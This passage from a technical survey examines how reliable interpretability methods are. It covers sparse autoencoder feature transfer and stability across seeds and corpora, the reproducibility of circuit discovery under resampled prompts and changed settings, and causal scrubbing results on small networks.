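On the later of the two layers studied, the best features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for a linear probe. A few features matched the linear probe on IDK and several did well on the equations, but they did badly on BoolQ. The linear probe failed on the questions about celebrities. Searching for features on BoolQ instead of SQuAD gave mostly worse results. BoolQ's unanswerable questions were made by pairing a question with the passage for a similar question, so they represent only one way for a question to be unanswerable.

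The earlier layer's dictionary contained good features for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not picked them. Finding them took labelled examples from those other datasets. Combining several features from the SQuAD search improved accuracy on SQuAD, but did no better than the best single feature on the other datasets.

Whether a feature transfers can also depend on what the test measures. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes between whether a feature stays inactive on unfamiliar inputs, whether it detects a concept reliably, and whether it covers all of the concept's meaning. For example, a living-room feature that never fires on French text gives no false positives there, but it also misses every French description of a living room.

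### Transfer in vision models

Autoencoders have done better in some tests on images. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained them on activations from three image networks. They then used ImageNet photographs to train one linear classifier on the original activations and another on the autoencoder's features. They tested both classifiers on pictures of the same 1,000 classes in other styles. The table shows the percentage of pictures each classifier got right.

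| Test pictures | DINOv2 | DINOv2 features | CLIP | CLIP features | ResNet | ResNet features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 75.00 | 75.46 | 70.16 | 72.54 | 68.61 | 66.38 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.18 | 63.38 | 53.50 | 53.83 | 28.75 | 25.37 |
| Photographs chosen to be hard | 58.19 | 61.83 | 42.07 | 39.56 | 5.00 | 2.61 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.15 | 66.31 | 57.54 | 55.77 | 27.34 | 23.21 |

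Across all three networks, the features helped in five comparisons and hurt in seven. For DINOv2, they improved transfer on three of the four tests, but the drop of nearly nine points on artworks outweighs those gains. Olson and colleagues still conclude that the features improve transfer, though they say more tuning might have raised the scores of the original activations. These classifiers could use every feature, so the losses on artworks cannot come from selecting the wrong ones.

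### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

An autoencoder's encoder is a fixed formula that training fits to the combinations of concepts in its corpus. Sparse coding, an older technique, has no such encoder. Given a dictionary W, it finds the code for each new input separately, by searching for the z that minimizes

½‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, compared the two on artificial activations, for which they knew the true concepts and directions. They withheld some combinations of concepts from training. For instance, concept 1 might appear with concept 2 but never with concept 3, so a probe for concept 1 could succeed in training by tracking concept 2. The test paired concept 1 with concept 3.

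With the true dictionary, sparse coding reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, for sets of 50 to 10,000 concepts, so the failures of autoencoders do not show that sparse codes are a bad idea. The autoencoders failed mainly because the directions in their dictionaries were far from the true ones. Keeping an autoencoder's dictionary and replacing its encoder with sparse coding hardly improved the results, though the team had expected the fitted encoder to be the main problem.

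A classical dictionary-learning method did better on small problems. With up to 500 concepts, it scored 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe, but with thousands of concepts it too failed to find the right directions. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 95.79% over eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.63% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.62% for a linear probe. The Gemma tests used ordinary held-out data because no public benchmark withholds combinations of real concepts, so the evidence for the method's advantage on new combinations comes only from the artificial data.

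A dictionary can also be wrong even when its reconstructions look good. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can miss most rare concepts, including ones a safety researcher may be looking for, and still reconstruct activations well, because rare concepts contribute little to the average error.

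### How the corpus shapes the dictionary

A concept that never occurs in the training text cannot get a feature. If a concept appears in a share p of a corpus's activations, and the activations are independent, the chance that it is missing from a sample of U activations is

(1 − p)^U

If a concept appears once in a million tokens, the chance that a sample misses it entirely is 37% for a million tokens and less than 0.01% for ten million. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) use this formula to motivate an experiment in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. The formula is only a rough guide because real activations are correlated.

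The experiment fixed the total amount of training and varied the number of distinct activations, which separates the effect of new information from that of repetition. Two autoencoders, each with a dictionary of about 16,000 features, were trained on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The first was trained on 128 million activations, used once each, and the second on one million, used 128 times each. On held-out text, the first explained 0.639 of the variance and the second 0.580. This is ordinary overfitting of the dictionary, and more data fixes it. In the longest runs, the benefit of new activations levelled off at roughly 20–40 million for dictionaries of this size and 160–320 million for dictionaries eight times larger.

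The held-out text in this test came from the same web corpus as the training text, so it could not reveal concepts missing from that corpus. Explained variance is also an average, so the levelling-off does not show that the dictionary has found the corpus's rare features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a good sparse dictionary recovers the most common features in its corpus, and a larger dictionary also recovers less common ones. If the assumption and conditions hold, dictionaries trained on different corpora should agree on the features that are common in both.

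The tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. Two features counted as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Dictionaries trained on different data had 26% to 59% of their features in common. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was at most 15% and usually near zero. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 also had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. These results are evidence that the features are not just products of one dataset, but 41% to 74% of a dictionary's features had no match when the data changed. The tests also did not cover models that generate text.

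Researchers recommend different training corpora. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that a broad corpus fills a dictionary's limited space with common patterns, and recommends training on a single domain, such as medical text. It concludes that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature such a domain needs, because little variance remained unexplained. That inference calls for caution, since reconstruction was a poor guide to which features an autoencoder had found in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) suggests that text unfamiliar to the model may produce "fake features", and instead trains on text that the model generated itself. Either choice fits the dictionary more closely to one kind of input, so a user with other inputs would still have to test it on them.

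### Another seed, another dictionary

Even on the same corpus, the features an autoencoder learns depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

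By this standard, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the others. Smaller dictionaries and longer training increased the overlap, and autoencoders trained with the λ penalty shared more features than TopK autoencoders.

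Some of the features without a partner were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in a detection test. Its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder might have concluded that the network has no feature for such citations. Testing the label on held-out data would not reveal this problem, because the label describes its own feature well.

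Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. This average is higher than the overlap in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and the rule for matching features compared only decoder directions.

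Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features, which fired less than half as often. The unstable features were also simpler. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Although the unstable features differed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Two people can describe positions on a floor with different pairs of axes, and neither pair is more correct. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement between seeds is of this kind. If so, it is a case of non-identifiability, and a claim about the region could be sound even if a claim about one feature in it was not. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often across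 seeds, and these reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary dictionaries.

Very small dictionaries vary less between random seeds. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), an autoencoder with 15 features, trained on whole sentences of a model's reasoning, had an average of 93.3% of its features match across five seeds.

### Autoencoders on random networks

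Even if features agreed between seeds, that would not show that they reflect something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then labelled a sample of features from each and took the fuzzing test with marked tokens.

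For the largest model, the trained network's scores overlapped with those of the random copies. In smaller models, the trained network had a clearer advantage. The team also replaced each token fed to the trained network with a fresh random vector, so the same word looked different every time. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the test can detect when there is nothing to describe.

A random network still turns each token into a consistent pattern of activations, so it has features that can be described. A feature that fires only on the word "river" is easy to label correctly, whether or not the network has learned anything about rivers. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how many different tokens activate each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts, while in the random copies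 most responded to only one token or a few. Trained networks therefore do contain features that random ones lack, but the average label score largely does not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely reporting results for random networks, along with a measure of how abstract the features are.

Korznikov and colleagues reversed this test by keeping a trained network, Gemma 2 2B, and restricting what the autoencoder could learn. One version fixed the feature directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder's weights at random values. A third let the directions move only slightly from their random starting points, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the team used features to edit facts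 in the model's output.

The third version is less random than it sounds, because training can still change its directions considerably. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any concept at right angles to that point. This is still below the 0.7 threshold that researchers use to decide whether two features are the same. An autoencoder can therefore do well on the standard tests with directions that would not count as a match for the concepts they seem to represent.

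## Would another sample of prompts or another analyst give the same circuit?

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same text can learn different features, and circuits have a similar problem. To find a circuit, a researcher must choose a set of prompts and several settings. Another researcher who makes other, equally reasonable choices may find a different circuit in the same model.

### How circuit discovery works

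Researchers usually search for a circuit with pairs of prompts that differ in one important detail. A standard task is indirect object identification. A language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In a corrupted version of the prompt, another name replaces the second "John", so the sentence no longer points to Mary. The search has four steps:

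1. Run the model on the original prompt, but give one edge the activation it has on the corrupted prompt. Researchers call this patching.
2. Score the edge by how much the output changes, for example by how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls.
3. Do this for every prompt and average the scores.
4. Keep the edges whose average effect is larger than a threshold, or keep a fixed number of edges with the largest effects.

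Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect of edge e on a prompt x with corrupted version x′ as

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here Mₑ(x) is the activation that the edge carries when the model reads x, and Y(x, m) is the output measure when the model reads x but the edge carries m. The second term is therefore the result of an ordinary run. The score used for selection is the average over n prompts:

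Ŝ(e) = (1/n) × [S(e, x₁, x₁′) + … + S(e, xₙ, xₙ′)]

Patching GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges one at a time on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs. Many researchers instead use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates every edge's effect at once from gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each activation. A popular version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between the corrupted and the original prompt. Another method, ACDC, removes edges one at a time and puts back any whose removal changes the output by a set threshold or more.

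The last step turns small differences in the averages into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an edge has a true average effect μ, its effect varies across prompts with standard deviation σ, and the threshold is τ. With n independent prompts, the chance that the edge passes is about

p = Φ((μ − τ)√n / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Two researchers with separate samples disagree about this edge with probability 2p(1 − p). If μ is 5% above the threshold, σ equals μ and n is 100, the edge passes 68% of the time and the researchers disagree 43% of the time. An edge with twice the threshold effect would pass almost every time, and with 10,000 prompts so would the borderline one.

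A circuit can therefore be unstable even if its strongest edges are stable. Suppose 40 edges are always included and another 120 are each included half of the time. Two circuits will have about 100 edges each and share about 70, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.54.

### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much the effect of patching an edge varies from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often about half the mean when they measured the effects exactly, and often larger than the mean when they used EAP's estimates. Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation, so these figures alone do not show that the final circuits are unstable.

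The team tested the circuits themselves on three tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. For each model and task, they made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets of the same general kind. The table shows averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

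| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share 72% of their edges. The Llama circuits varied more than those of GPT-2 small.

Surprisingly, redrawing the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that sampling noise affects individual edges, while the general mechanism is less sensitive to wording. But the comparison is imperfect, because a bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, and the paraphrase average leaves out verb agreement, whose prompts the team did not paraphrase.

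The paper proposes calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. It describes this number as tentative. Researchers can also check how much of the instability comes from small samples by repeating the search at several sample sizes. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) does this for image models, with 20 circuits per class at each size from 8 to 128 examples.

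A fixed minimum Jaccard index, such as 0.8, is easier to reach with large circuits because they overlap more by chance. If two researchers each picked k of a network's N edges at random, their expected index would be about k/(2N − k), which is 0.003 for 200 of GPT-2 small's edges. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) found overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three resamples, for six models and two tasks. Their circuits were made of whole components instead of edges and kept 70% of them, so random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.54.

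The Jaccard index also counts a difference in size as disagreement. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit, compared circuits across random seeds. On indirect object identification, the median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was only 0.53, but 93% of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one, so the circuits differed mainly in how many edges they included.

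### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the analysis, running seven versions of the search on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They compared each circuit with the median one, the most typical of the seven. On the date task, one version's circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.086 with the median circuit, and on indirect object identification another's had 0.071.

These figures come from very small circuits. On the date task, the two circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three. Even if the larger had contained all of the smaller, the index would have been only 0.36. On indirect object identification, they had nine and six edges and shared one. Each of the seven circuits for that task gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so none was a good explanation.

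Faithful circuits can also differ in their components. Seth and colleagues compared six search methods on GPT-2 small. The circuit found by one of them, CD-T, reproduced most of the model's behaviour, but its 15 highest-ranked components included none of the 15 attention heads that earlier research had identified for the task. Twelve of its top 15 were MLP layers, the other main type of component in a language model.

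Mahale studied such choices on a much larger scale, using GPT-2 small and indirect object identification. The study was preregistered, with the analysis and criteria fixed before the main run. It varied seven choices:

- the method for scoring edges
- the method of ablation
- the way of corrupting prompts
- the measure of a circuit's success
- the threshold for its size
- the prompt format
- the random seed that selects the prompts

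Every option came from published software. One scoring method crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the rest produced no circuit that met the threshold. The share of specifications without a usable circuit was 0.3% for one of the four measures of success and 78% for another, so the measure with the lowest share accounts for 52% of the usable circuits.

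The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. Differences in circuit size probably explain much of this low overlap, because a third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even when a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their Jaccard index is only 0.001.

Mahale was mainly interested in what a company would report about its model. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers do most of the work (early, middle or late) and how many components take part. If n_c of the N specifications give statement c, the chance that two different specifications give different statements is

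F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

This flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement (41.1% of specifications) was that the behaviour came from many components, mostly in early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it came from a few components, mostly in late layers. The table shows how the flip rate changes when paired specifications have something in common.

| Pairs compared | Flip rate (%) |
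|---|---|
| All specifications | 73.2 |
| Same seed for selecting prompts | 73.1 |
| Same measure of success | 59.4 |
| Same circuit size | 27.5 |
| Same circuit size, statement mentions only layers | 27.1 |
| Random sets of edges of the same size | 42.3 |

The discovered circuits were more stable than random ones of equal size, so the search does find something about the model. But the order reverses between 500 and 2,000 edges. Random sets of 1,000 edges always led to the same statement because they touch every component in the model, while discovered circuits of that size led to different statements in 51% of pairs.

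### A criterion for regulators

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale argues that a circuit is useful evidence for this only if a second competent analyst would file something compatible, and proposes a test:

1. List every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
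2. Publish the program that turns circuits into statements.
3. Run all the specifications and find π*, the share that gives the most common statement.
4. Accept the statement only if π* ≥ 1 − α, where α is the disagreement that the regulator will tolerate.

Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require a π* of at least 0.80, but the actual value was 0.41. Even the simplest explanation for a person affected by the system's decision, which had only two possible statements, reached 0.73.

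The test is a proposal for standards bodies, not part of the Act. Its main advantage is that a regulator would not have to decide which settings are correct. But it measures agreement rather than truth, so random sets of 1,000 edges would pass with a perfect score. The result also depends on which settings the analyst lists, since adding several similar ones gives their shared answer more weight. Mahale's figures come from one model and one task, and a preregistered replication on the model Pythia-160m had not yet been run when the paper appeared.

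### Did the choice of prompts matter?

The two studies seem to conflict. Méloux and colleagues found that resampling the prompts changed many edges, but Mahale found that fixing the seed that selects the prompts lowered the flip rate by only 0.09 percentage points.

This is partly because they measured different things. Two circuits can differ in a quarter of their edges and still have most of their components in the same layers, so Mahale's statements can stay the same when the circuit changes.

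Mahale's figure also does not measure the effect of changing the seed alone. Suppose there were ten possible statements and every combination of settings and seed produced one at random. Changing only the seed would then change the statement 90% of the time. Two analysts with the same seed but different settings would also disagree 90% of the time, so fixing the seed would not lower the flip rate. Mahale's result therefore shows that using the same prompts would not bring analysts with different settings into agreement, but not that a circuit would stay the same with a new sample of prompts.

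### Different circuits, same computation

Different circuits might still implement the same mechanism. If a model has several routes for the same information, a search may keep one route on one run and another on the next. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model reads five words, followed by a target word and ten unrelated words. It then sees the first five again and has to produce the target. The team drew the words from four ranges of frequency, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC on three samples from each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

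Average overlaps ranged from 0.37 in the largest model to 0.79 in the smallest. Circuits from the same frequency range overlapped only 0.01 to 0.03 more than circuits from different ranges. Yet a circuit kept between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on average when the team tested it on another sample from its own range. Edges that the search selected in only one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions almost as much as in their own. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to match the full circuits almost exactly.

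The method can detect real differences. The team trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the same tests showed that the two circuits did different things.

Mahale objects that the circuits in the GPT-2 study are not interchangeable, because whether one circuit was right on a prompt barely predicted whether another was. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. However, the smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, so they had little working computation to share.

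Kappa can also be low for accurate circuits that rely on the same mechanism. In the four larger Pythia models, the circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96%, and pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. Two circuits with independent errors would agree on about 79% of prompts at 88% accuracy and 92% at 96% accuracy. So the agreement in this study was also close to chance, even though the circuits transferred almost perfectly. The transfer tests and the shared edges are stronger evidence for a common mechanism.

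This evidence comes from one narrow copying task and a smaller replication on verb agreement, and most of it uses one search method with fixed settings. It supports the view that different samples can lead to equivalent circuits, but it does not show that the circuits from Mahale's very different settings are equivalent.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient, because it keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Tested this way, the connections shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.99. When the team kept only the selected connections, accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62.

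Unstable edges may not matter for some uses, such as building steering vectors. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds these vectors from circuits of autoencoder features. With two new samples of examples, the edges overlapped by only 0.58 to 0.77, but the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97, because each vector is an average over many features. The instability is still a problem for a researcher who wants to name the edges responsible for a behaviour.

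### Different templates, different circuits

Sometimes the differences between circuits are real. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on a task and compared the circuits. The prompts came from several templates, or sentence patterns. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. The researchers found that circuits depended on the template in both models and all three tasks they examined this way.

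A circuit found by averaging over several templates may describe a mixture of mechanisms, and its edges will depend on how many prompts of each type the sample contains. Collecting more prompts from the same templates would make the average more stable, but would not show which circuit the model uses for a new template. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in endless ways. In one case, they tried to encourage plural verbs by patching a circuit found on a different prompt, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

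This seems at odds with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrase, but their circuits were averages over whole datasets. An average can stay stable even when the model uses different circuits for different prompts.

Wu and colleagues also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits. As the models became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may have been reusing the same few components across tasks.

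### Reducing the noise

Wu and colleagues' own search method, CEAP, makes the scores less noisy. Like EAP-IG, it moves from the corrupted prompt to the original in K steps and records the gradient gₖ and the activation aₖ at each step. The two methods combine these differently:

EAP-IG score = Σₖ gₖ × (a_K − a₀)/K

CEAP score = Σₖ gₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

EAP-IG spreads the total change in the activation evenly over the steps, while CEAP uses the change that occurred at each step. Suppose there are two steps. In the first, the gradient is 0 and the activation stays at 0. In the second, the gradient is 4 and the activation rises to 1. The output changes by about 4, and CEAP gives a score of 4, while EAP-IG gives 2.

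The team compared the methods on four models and three tasks, using four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. The team ran the comparison separately for each template, so the improvement applies to sampling noise, not to the choice of templates.

### Keeping what different settings agree on

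Another approach is to run the search with several settings and keep the edges that the results share. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) starts from an attribution graph, which shows how features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder influence one another on a single prompt. It prunes the graph at several thresholds and gives each edge a stability score, the share of the resulting circuits that contain it. The consensus circuit keeps only edges with a score of 1.

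If each circuit contained the next smaller one, the consensus would be the smallest circuit, so Parekh combined strict thresholds for features with loose ones for edges, and the reverse. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than all the circuits combined, and retained 81% and 89% of the total influence in the graph.

Parekh then tested the consensus circuit on 20 prompts by replacing its activations with those from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards the other answer 57% as far as patching every feature that appeared in any of the circuits. Patching the same number of randomly chosen features moved it 20% as far. On 44 of 50 Gemma prompts, the best single setting retained more influence than the consensus, but a researcher would not know in advance which setting that was.

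The consensus accounts only for the choice of thresholds. All the circuits come from the same graph, so an error in the graph may appear in every circuit. The tests also used only short factual prompts and small models.

### Certified stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (*Certified Circuits*, 2026) offer a mathematical guarantee of stability under small changes to the data. Their method deletes each example with probability p, runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component in the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs select it, and certifies the component as outside the circuit if more than τ reject it. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out.

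The guarantee covers up to r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all the edited examples and its result is the same as before. The edits can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share was above τ, it stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½, which gives

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For images, the default settings are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so r is 1.

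The formula guarantees only that each component keeps a majority of the votes after such edits, although Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged by them. Suppose a search always selects a component unless one particular image is in the data. Adding that image would put it in 40% of the runs and lower the component's share of the votes from 100% to 60%, so the method would abstain.

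The team tested certified circuits for 100 classes of images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for circuits from the standard search, and were about half the size of the standard circuits. On photographs chosen to be hard, the certified circuits scored 94% and the standard ones 60%. But the team tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. The full network recognized only 7% of the hard photographs, so a circuit that scores 94% on them may be useful, but it does not reproduce how the network handles them.

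The results for GPT-2 small are easier to interpret. On three language tasks, certified circuits were as accurate as EAP-IG circuits with 38% to 75% fewer edges. On a different set of prompts for a harder version of indirect object identification, certified circuits raised accuracy from 85% to 91%.

A guarantee for one edit is much weaker than a guarantee for a fresh sample, which replaces every example. With larger datasets, the guarantee covers more edits, up to 59 in the paper's tests. When the team repeated the search on other sets of images, certified circuits usually overlapped more than standard ones, so they may be more stable in practice than the guarantee requires. The guarantee does not cover changes to the scoring method, the type of ablation or the other settings that produced such different statements in Mahale's study.

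## What does causal scrubbing test, and what can it not reject?

A circuit identifies the parts of a network that carry out a behaviour, but not what each part computes. Ablating everything outside the circuit does not test, for example, the claim that one attention head checks whether brackets are balanced. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method for testing such claims. The researcher works out which activations could change without affecting the behaviour if the claim were true, changes them all at once, and measures how much worse the network performs.

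### Swapping activations between inputs

A causal scrubbing hypothesis consists of two graphs and a match between them. One graph is the network, divided into parts. The other is a simple program whose steps compute features people can understand. The match pairs each step with one part of the network. If the hypothesis is correct, parts with no matching step do not matter to the behaviour.

Redwood Research gives the example of a network that takes three numbers as input. The hypothesis is that part A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D computes whether at least one of the two is. The hypothesis is also that the third number and another part, C, do not matter.

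The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so A should represent the same thing on both. The researcher can therefore run the network on (5, 6, 7) but give A its activation from (8, 0, 4). The researcher can't make the same swap for B, because the second numbers are 6 and 0, and only 6 is greater than 3. The researcher can make it for D, because each input has at least one number greater than 3.

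The full method works backwards from the output and combines many swaps. One run for (5, 6, 7) might go like this:

1. For D, draw a random input that gives D's feature the same value, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 5, 1). Keep the 9 and take the other two numbers that A reads from a random input.
3. For B, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on the second number, such as (2, 1, 6). Keep the 1 and again randomize the rest.
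4. For C, use the activation from any input.
5. Compute D and the output from these activations, and compare the output with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

B now reads a 1 where the original input had a 6. The hypothesis allows this because only D's result should affect the output.

The researcher repeats this many times and averages the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. The usual score is

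performance recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_network)

L_network is the normal loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_random is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs. A score of 100% means the average loss is the same after the swaps. Redwood Research prefers swaps to setting activations to zero or an average, because a swapped-in activation is one the network really produces. The swap removes only the activation's connection to the current input.

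### Results on two small networks

The first test used a small network that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The first of the hypothesis's three claims was that three attention heads supply the answer, with two checking that the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and one checking that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. The second and third claims described how these heads get their information. Testing the first claim with the second recovered 88% of the network's performance, testing it with the third recovered 84%, and testing all three together recovered 72%. More specific hypotheses usually score lower because they allow more swaps.

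The second test examined induction heads, which help a language model continue repeated text. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley" and later "Durs". An induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Durs" and copies it, "ley". In the standard account, an earlier head marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head attends to the token whose mark matches the current token.

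*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* splits this account into three claims about what the head searches with, what it searches through and what it copies. Tested separately, the claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of performance, but together they recovered only 35%, so the team revised the hypothesis.

| Version | Main change | Performance recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard account | 35 |
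| 1 | Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 62 |
| 2 | Matches up to three tokens instead of one | 76 |
| 3 | Leaves four first-layer heads untouched in the search | 91 |
| 4 | Like version 2, but treats three of those heads as if they read only the current token | 86 |
| 5 | Adds a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 89 |

Version 3 scored highest, but the team wanted a more specific hypothesis and went on to version 4.

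The team did not report a score on data that they had not used to revise the hypothesis. The passages came from validation data, which is held out from the language model's training. But the team scored every version of the hypothesis on these passages and used the scores to guide the next version, so the passages were part of the hypothesis's extraction set. The team also paired each passage with the same second passage for the swaps in every experiment. This makes the versions easier to compare, but the revisions could have fitted those particular pairs.

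The resulting generalization gap is probably small for the early revisions, which make broad changes such as matching three tokens instead of one. Version 5 is at greater risk of overfitting because its rule is a list of cases, such as when the previous token is "a", "an" or part of certain quotation marks, and the team wrote it after looking at how the head behaved on example text. The scores also apply only to tokens after which induction tends to help, and they were lower when the team included all tokens.

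### What do the percentages mean?

Scores from the two tests are not comparable because the tests use different baselines. For induction, a score of 0% corresponds to the loss when the induction heads receive an unrelated passage. Giving them that passage raises the loss only from 0.160 to 0.213, so the improvement from 35% to 86% is a change in loss of about 0.027.

For parentheses, a score of 0% means the loss with shuffled answers, which is 4.30. This baseline is very easy to beat, because the network is confident and shuffling makes it confidently wrong. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, and a model that ignored its input and always gave that probability of "balanced" would score 87%, with a loss of 0.57. The full hypothesis scored 72%, with a loss of 1.22.

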